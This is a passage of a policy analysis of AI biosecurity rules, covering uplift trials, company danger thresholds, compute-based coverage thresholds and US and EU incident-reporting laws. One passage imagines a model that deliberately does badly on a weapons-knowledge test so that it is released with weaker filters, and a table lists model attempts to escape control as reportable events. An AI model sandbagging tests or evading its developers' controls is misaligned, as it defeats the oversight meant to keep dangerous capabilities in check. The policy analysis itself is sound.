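Because most trials will be inconclusive, it matters a great deal what a rule requires when people are unsure. Suppose a company's only evidence is the estimate of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Its safety policy requires extra safeguards if it cannot rule out that the model at least doubles a novice's chance of success. A law requires it to report if it reasonably believes that the model has that effect.

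If the uncertainty around the estimate has the usual bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the probability of a doubling or more is about 13%. The company plainly cannot rule that out, so it must apply the safeguards. But a sensible person would not look at a 13% chance and think the thing true, so the company has nothing to report. The outcome also depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Probability, given the estimate | "Cannot rule out" rule | "Reasonable belief" rule |
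|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps at all | 85.5% | Safeguards | Probably a report |
| It at least doubles success | About 13% | Safeguards | No report |
| It multiplies success by more than 2.62 | 2.5% | Depends on how sure the company must be | No report |

A legislature that wants early warnings could therefore keep "reasonable belief" and choose a lower threshold, such as any measurable uplift, but it would then receive many reports about models that help only slightly. Or it could keep the doubling threshold and require a report whenever a company cannot rule out that a model meets it.

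The two rules also encourage trials of different sizes. A trial with ten people can almost never rule anything out, so under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company that wants to avoid the safeguards has to pay for a large trial. Under "reasonable belief", a trial that small will rarely convince anyone, so a company that would rather not report has a reason to keep its trials small. A law built on reasonable belief would work better if it also set a minimum standard for testing.

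The "cannot rule out" standard can be impossible to satisfy, because no trial could rule out a doubling of a rare enough harm. Under the cost-ratio rule, that is tolerable when the standard triggers a filter that blocks some biology questions, but much less so when it triggers a measure that takes a product off the market.

### Precautionary activation in 2025

Anthropic had already built this kind of rule into its policy. Under the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". Otherwise it had to apply stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). An uncertain result therefore counted against using the ordinary protections. Anthropic had set this burden of proof in an October 2024 revision, when it stopped relying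 on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which included filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the weights. The relevant threshold was significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining CBRN weapons and using them. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that the acquisition trials contributed to the decision to add the protections. Adding safeguards because of doubt about a danger threshold is a precautionary activation.

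OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what novices could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent met this standard, but it treated the agent as High and turned on the matching safeguards.

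The laboratory trial does not prove that these were false alarms. Participants who had Claude Opus 4 and several OpenAI models, without filters, did not complete more of the central tasks than people with only the internet. But the trial had too few people to rule out a substantial effect, and it left out the acquisition of materials, which was the subject of Anthropic's own trial. Neither company had claimed that its model was dangerous, so a later finding of little uplift would not show that either had reasoned badly.

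Both companies kept selling their products, although activating such safeguards costs them some money and annoys legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block. The two decisions show that companies will accept weak proof for a safeguard they choose and design themselves, but that is poor evidence that anyone should accept equally weak proof for a government order.

### Anthropic's weapons thresholds in 2026

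By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Their current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them.

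CB-2 concerns new weapons and much stronger groups. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic's baseline is what such a team could do with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company can't argue that its new model adds little because last year's model was already dangerous.

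In June 2026 Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as having crossed CB-1, but admitted that it was hard to be fully confident of this. Given the model's other results, the company would classify it as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", a stronger presumption than the one it had used for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier.

The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. In one exercise, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair designed a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams spent 16 hours on plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so there was no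 control group to measure uplift against, and with only six teams, one unusually able biologist could have changed the ranking.

A separate chemical trial did have a control group. Seven chemists used the model, and three controls had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift there too. Reviewers across the exercises found the model fast and strong on the literature, but also found that it invented citations, made arithmetic errors, proposed overoptimistic plans and rarely produced a new idea they thought worthwhile. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release.

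Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but was near the border, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a world-class specialist. A model that can't do this could still make a team that already has good scientists considerably more likely to succeed.

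Anthropic used two standards of proof in the same document. For known weapons, doubt was enough to treat the threshold as crossed, but for new ones the company weighed the evidence and decided that the model fell below the threshold, despite serious doubt. This mattered less than it might have because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biology, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar division in September. But if Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, another part of its policy would have applied, under which it plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share recommendations with policymakers.

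CB-2's threshold is also far higher than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53, since it concerns events on the scale of a pandemic that killed millions. A model well short of CB-2 could therefore still pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it. Anthropic says in a footnote that its policy does not use any statutory definition, and that the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

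### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not specify where to set them or how much proof to require. New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. California can penalize a company that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger takes on a heavier legal duty than one that promises them only after confirming the danger.

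This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can easily break a precise, cautious threshold and be shown to have broken it, but nobody can say with confidence when it has failed to respond to an "unacceptable" risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of vague language when it scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

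Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a condition outsiders could measure, and most companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject does not fully explain the low marks.

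The scores need some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Their criteria adapt a risk management model that Siméon Campos, a co-author, had helped to develop, and a reader who thinks aviation is a poor guide to AI would choose different criteria. But the written words matter most to a court, and the assessment of those is hard to dismiss.

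Companies can also change their thresholds. On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from many people gaining unfiltered access, and that this was more likely to result from a method of bypassing the filters than from theft.

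A year later, Anthropic revised CB-2, two weeks before publishing its findings on Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. Under the earlier wording, the finding that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced groups would have been much harder to distinguish from a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that writes its own test can revise it when it already has a good idea of how its next model will perform, though the new wording may well describe the danger better.

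Anthropic made the largest revision to its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

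Anthropic now commits itself to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known chemical and biological weapons. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a stricter standard, which requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. The company also stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels, saying such lists had proved too rigid. In their place, it promised to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

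Anthropic's promise to delay a model became much narrower. It now applies only to models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors who do are containing the risk. A model that crossed CB-1 or CB-2 and no other threshold would not trigger the promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but a regulator could not easily enforce that commitment.

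Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose a more exact way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Before a trial begins, evaluators define who counts as a non-expert, what kind of attack the plans must cover and how large an improvement counts as "material uplift". In their version, each scenario involves an attack meant to cause 100 or more casualties, except for the nuclear one, which concerns the theft and transfer of material. Experts grade the plans without knowing who had access to AI. Some participants plan with the model from the start, while others plan without it and revise their work with it the next day.

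Uplift is material only if at least one measure of a plan's quality improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant and be at least a tenth of the scale. The test for significance becomes stricter as the number of measures grows. With 20 comparisons, for instance, each must be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the 5% level, because otherwise at least one would probably look significant by chance.

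The team tried this on a model before its release, with 527 participants across the four types of weapon. Only the radiological plans met the test. The developers then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a second round the model no longer met the test. A regulator could repeat a procedure like this and compare the results across companies, which most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read hardly allow. But the procedure requires firm proof of uplift, so it has the opposite bias to a "cannot rule out" rule. With roughly 45 people in each group for each type of weapon, a real but moderate improvement could easily fail to meet the test.

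The same trial also shows why SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" is hard to apply. Gupta and colleagues separately asked whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The share that were exceeded the team's 10% threshold for all four types of weapon, ranging from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical ones. If a court read the phrase as describing the quality of the help, this model would have met that part of the definition for every type of weapon in the statute, but it would have met it for only one if the court required a material improvement over public sources.

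## Which models are covered, and the lower computing threshold for biology

A reporting rule applies only once a model or its developer passes a coverage threshold, which in US laws is usually 10^26 training operations. From October 2023 to January 2025, federal policy also had a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill have no similar threshold, so they leave out models such as Evo 2, which can generate DNA sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome.

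### Why laws count operations

A developer can work out a model's training computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's knowledge of virology. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. Few companies can afford 10^26 operations, so a threshold there exempts almost all others. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend computation as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, but they call it an "imperfect proxy for risk".

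The usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that the model processes in training. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter about once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is six. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

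Officials mostly have to rely on the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical means of checking them.

### The biology threshold of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data",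 meaning the order of the units in DNA, RNA or proteins.

A model was covered if it passed the threshold, whether or not the company suspected it was dangerous. The order did not explain why the threshold for biology was 10^23. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, already exceeded it by a factor of six, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

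The biology threshold did not fit well with the rest of the order, which was about "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and were useful in a wide range of contexts. Few protein or DNA models meet all of those conditions. The clause that set the two computing thresholds covered "any model" above them, so the developer of a biological model above the threshold probably had to report it anyway, but could have argued otherwise.

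In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers of such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), which would have required regular notices of any training run above 10^26 operations and of very large computing clusters. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It left biological models to "a separate survey", so the proposed rule did not include the lower threshold for biology that the same administration had created. The proposal also defined "company" to include universities and research centers, which build many biological models.

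The rule was still a proposal that November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says that a later order, number 14292, renewed one of its other biosecurity measures, a condition on federal research funding that concerns the screening of synthetic DNA orders. That condition applies to people who buy DNA, not people who train models.

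### Evo 2 and the thresholds

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* called Evo 2 the largest AI model for biology to date. The model was trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species and can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences.

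Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the full version has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single DNA letter. The formula gives

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 operations,

which is also their own estimate. That is more than 22 times the old biology line. But it is less than a quarter of the 10^25 used in the EU's AI Act, and Evo 2 would need about 44 times as much training to reach the American 10^26.

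Evo 2 was also released in a smaller version, Evo 2 7B, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. This model has 6.5 billion parameters, which puts its training compute at 9.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the old threshold. Using the rounded figure of seven billion from its name would give 1.01 × 10^23, just above the threshold.

Larger discrepancies are possible. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The correct count gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Someone who counted every parameter would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's line. These are estimates from Brixi and colleagues for several models, with the smaller Evo 2 added from the formula:

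| Model | Trained on | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 7B | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | Just below the old biology line |
| xTrimo Large | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | Above the old biology line, below all current ones |
| ESM 3 Large | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Above the old biology line, below all current ones |
| Evo 2 40B | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Above the old biology line, below all current ones |
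| DeepSeek V3 | Mostly text | 3.28 × 10^24 | Below all current lines |
| Llama 3.1 Large | Mostly text | 3.64 × 10^25 | Above the EU line, below the US ones |

### Coverage today

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below this threshold.

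American laws set the computing threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and add tests of company size. Under SB 53, the revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation still meets the size test (DLA Piper, 2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same two figures in New York's law. Illinois's SB 315 also combines 10^26 operations with a company-size test. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act bill has two size classes.

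| Rule | Computing threshold | Company-size test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (a presumption) | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act bill, "large" developer | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act bill, "very large" developer | 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |

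Size tests indicate which developers can afford to comply, but they are a poor guide to which might build something dangerous. A start-up that has spent $3 billion of investors' money on training frontier models and sold $60 million of services in three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act bill but not in California or New York. If it had sold only $40 million, it would not be a large developer under any of the three.

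New York's original law would have covered this company either way. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains that the law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models, and exempted accredited colleges doing academic research. The law also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. Training such a model can take far fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 has no explicit provision for it. A 2026 amendment replaced New York's spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

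### "Broad data" and "generality"

A lower computing threshold alone would probably not bring Evo 2 under the American rules. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill all apply only to foundation models, which they define as having broad training data and general uses. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA and produces only DNA. The definitions were plainly written with chatbots in mind, and it is doubtful that they cover a model that cannot answer a question in English. A lawyer could still argue that Evo 2 qualifies, because its data come from every domain of life and Brixi and colleagues call it a "foundation model" with "generalist" abilities.

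Europe has a similar gap. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* cites official guidelines under which a model counts as general-purpose only if it used more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 easily meets the computing condition. The article suggests that the EU's AI Office could clarify that some biological models already meet the language condition. That reading has some basis, since a DNA sequence is a string of letters, but a developer could reasonably object that DNA is not a language people speak.

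### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, its computing, revenue and spending thresholds. It would require a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

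Those instructions conflict with the limit on the Under Secretary's power. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of that ability. If the Under Secretary concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations could now help people make weapons, only Congress could extend the law to them.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25. Most of the 81 will probably be well behind the frontier by then, and a regulator could waste a lot of time on them unless the threshold rises. Forbidding reductions also protects small developers from an official who suddenly decides to cover them. But neither concern requires a complete ban on reductions. Congress could allow a reduction after public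 notice and a finding that smaller models present the same risk. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, without specifying a direction. The European Commission can also move its threshold either way.

### Should biology have its own threshold?

The main argument for a separate threshold is that biological models need much less computation to become capable. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that these tools have narrower uses and narrower training data than chatbots. A regulator who looks only at a general computing threshold may therefore notice them too late, and they may take many years to reach it. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov used data on more than 360 biological models and found that the models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 before their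 growth slowed notably.

But a biology threshold would have the same problem with efficiency as a general one. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10^23 operations today would need only about 1.25 × 10^22 in three years, and would fall below the threshold. Developers can also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. Brixi and colleagues saw a version of this with Evo 2. When they generated more candidate sequences and used other models to select the best, their designs matched the intended pattern more closely, without further training.

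Evo 2 also shows that training computation is only loosely related to danger. Its developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The model's predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The model that exceeded the old threshold by the largest factor in the table was therefore nearly useless for one of the tasks that most worried biosecurity experts. A smaller model trained on the excluded viruses could be much better at that task and still fall below that threshold. Brixi and colleagues also caution that further training for a specific task might undo the protection. Anyone can download Evo 2, so its developers would not necessarily know if this happened.

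The other common objection is that reporting burdens researchers. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. If there were 15 of them, that would be about 333 hours each, or $33,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A technology company can easily absorb that, but for a university laboratory it might be a large part of a graduate student's salary. Suppose one report in a hundred led to action that prevented the harm. Under the cost-ratio rule, a $33,000 report would then be worthwhile against a $1 billion harm only if the probability of that harm were above 0.33%. Few ordinary protein models could plausibly be that dangerous. For a $1 trillion pandemic, the required probability falls to about 0.0003%, which is much more plausible for a model that can design viruses, though nobody has a reliable estimate.

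The risk from a biological model also depends on who would benefit from it. The uplift trials mostly tested whether chatbots help beginners, and a beginner would struggle to use a DNA model at all. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats chatbots and open biological tools, which lower barriers for inexperienced people, as the most immediate danger, and AI-assisted design of pathogens as the gravest long-term danger. This supports monitoring biological models now, but not restricting them based on their size. Requiring a short notice to the government when someone trains a model above 10^23 operations would cost far less than the 2024 rule and would show officials who is building which models. Stricter requirements should depend on better evidence of danger than an operation count.

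### Thresholds based on data or capability

Several proposals would supply that evidence by examining a model's training data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommended that regulators begin with two groups of biological models. The first is models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data. The second is models trained with less computation on "especially sensitive biological data" that is not widely accessible. Evo 2 would belong to neither group, because its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations and its developers published the training data.

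Including structure data would close a gap in the 2023 order, which mentioned only sequences and so arguably missed models that learn mainly from the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The word "primarily" was another weakness, because a developer could have mixed dangerous viral data into a much larger body of ordinary text, and the model would no longer have been trained primarily on biological data. A rule based on sensitive data should therefore depend on whether the data are present, not on their share of the total.

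More recent proposals would control the data directly. Governments would limit access to a narrow class of newly produced biological data that could give models dangerous abilities, and leave the rest open. Removing the viral genomes from Evo 2's training data had the intended effect, which suggests that this could work. ESM3, the protein model, also became noticeably weaker when its developers left out viral proteins. But a government can't recall data that laboratories around the world have already copied, and somebody would have to decide which new experiments belong in the restricted class.

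Other proposals focus on what models can do. The Belfer Center recommends that the government define safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them, much like the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations. Its proposal is for frontier models, but the same approach could work for biological ones. A developer whose model exceeds 10^23 operations could run a standard set of tests like those run on Evo 2, and make a full report only if the model did well on dangerous tasks. This would spare most ordinary research from full reporting and identify dangerous models more reliably than a threshold based on size. Regulators could not introduce such a rule immediately, because Brixi and colleagues found few examples of biological models being tested for risks in this way.

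## What developers must report, on what belief, and how fast

A reporting law has to specify which events a developer must report, how sure the developer must be that one has happened, and how soon the report is due. Three American states have passed such rules, and the FRONTIER Act bill would add federal ones. Under all four, a developer that finds in testing that its model could help someone make a weapon has to file an incident report only after such help has led to harm. Another bill in Congress would require developers to report the capability itself, and the European Union expects them to describe it to a regulator before they release the model.

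The state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, came first. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its present form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to it (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act bill follows the same structure in the text the U.S. House of Representatives printed in July. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed a different structure in June in the *AI Incident Reporting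 Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A Code of Practice supplies the details. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to comply, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

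| Law or bill | Triggering event | Required belief | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; dangerous deception by the model | The developer has discovered the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
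| RAISE Act (New York) | As in SB 53 | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in SB 53 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | The state's emergency agency and its Attorney General; a suitable authority for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
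| FRONTIER Act bill | As in SB 53, except that stolen weights and loss of control count without any injury | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; a law enforcement agency for imminent risk | $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation |
| AI Incident Reporting Act bill | Dangerous capabilities, including weapons uplift; attempts by the model to escape control; theft of weights; near misses | The developer knows or reasonably believes it | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million, with each day a new offense |
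| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

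The table understates how much the penalties differ. In all three states, the fine for failing to report applies only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but these laws set no fine if they don't. The FRONTIER Act bill would penalize any frontier developer, and a report ten days late could cost up to $10 million, or $20 million under Moran's bill. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million for breaking the EU's AI Act, but not for breaking the voluntary Code.

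### When help with a weapon becomes an incident

Suppose a company becomes certain, after thorough testing, that its model could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon. Nobody has stolen the model, it has followed every instruction, and it has caused no harm. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the company has no critical safety incident to report, however strong its evidence, because none of the events on the laws' lists has happened. The only listed event that covers help with weapons is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a company can discover such a risk long before it causes harm.

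Even actual harm may not be enough, because none of the laws specifies how much of the harm in the definition of catastrophic risk must occur before the risk has "materialized". If someone used a model's advice in an attack meant to kill hundreds, but injured only 12 people, the company could argue that no catastrophe had taken place. The Attorney General could reply that the attack did cause harm and was the kind the legislature feared. The second reading better suits a law meant to warn officials, but the first is not absurd. If the police arrested the attacker before he hurt anyone, there would be no incident under either reading.

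A test result could count in one case, because the list includes a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, unless it does so in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge so that the company releases it with weaker filters. The exclusion would probably not apply, because the test was designed to measure knowledge, not to provoke deception. The hidden knowledge would also help to show that the deception had materially increased the catastrophic risk. The company would then have to report the result, though it would have no incident to report if the model had answered the same questions honestly and well.

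The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require earlier reports of stolen weights and loss of control than the three state laws do. If someone stole a model's weights, the state laws would require an incident report only if the theft led to a death or injury, perhaps months later. Under the bill, the company would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had happened. This matters for weapons because a thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

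The federal bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it adds cyber weapons to the four CBRN types. Help below expert level would therefore qualify if it were not publicly available. But the bill keeps the harm requirement, so the company with the alarming chemical test would still not have to report the result.

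Moran's bill would fill this gap. It covers "capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of CBRN or explosive weapons, if the model helps people who would otherwise lack the ability and the danger could be serious. The company would have to report the chemical test even if no customer had ever used the model. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models to cover, using capability or other thresholds, so the bill could cover a DNA model that the other laws' definitions exclude.

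The same bill would require developers to report near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, a user's incompetence or a third party prevented it. This clause would require a report if police arrested a would-be attacker without the company's help, but not if the company's own filters had stopped him.

### Reasonable belief and discovery

Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. The test is what a sensible person would conclude from those facts, so the period can begin before anyone at the company reaches that conclusion. If a security engineer finds on Monday morning that an unknown account copied most of a model's weights overnight, the report is probably due by Thursday morning, even if a committee of executives doesn't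 agree until that evening that it was a theft.

The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what an employee learns in the course of her work as known to her employer, so a company would be unwise to rely on the defense that no executive had seen the logs. It would need a way to get alarms quickly to someone who can file a report.

Reasonable belief is much harder to reach when the incident involves help with a weapon. Under the state laws, a company would need grounds to think that serious harm had occurred, that its model had contributed materially, that the help was expert-level, and that the attacker could not have found substantially the same information in public sources. A company that is 80% sure of each point, given the ones before it, is only about 41% sure of all four. It might learn of an attack from the news on the first day and still lack a reasonable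 belief weeks later that a critical safety incident had occurred.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define the word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reads this as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, a company that takes a month to confirm an incident has 45 days from the first alarm to report it, and the law gives it little reason to investigate faster. A court could decide that the company discovered the incident earlier, when the evidence became overwhelming, but the text does not clearly require this.

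In New York, Hochul at first proposed California's deadline and standard. According to Route Fifty, legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test in negotiations over the version she signed in December 2025. The state kept both when it rewrote the law the following March to bring it closer to California's. Hochul's concession was substantial, because the standard of belief can delay a report by far more than the 12 days between the two deadlines.

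New York requires a company to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company could claim that this lets it choose the later deadline. The better reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first, since the second option would otherwise have no effect. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the reference to a determination.

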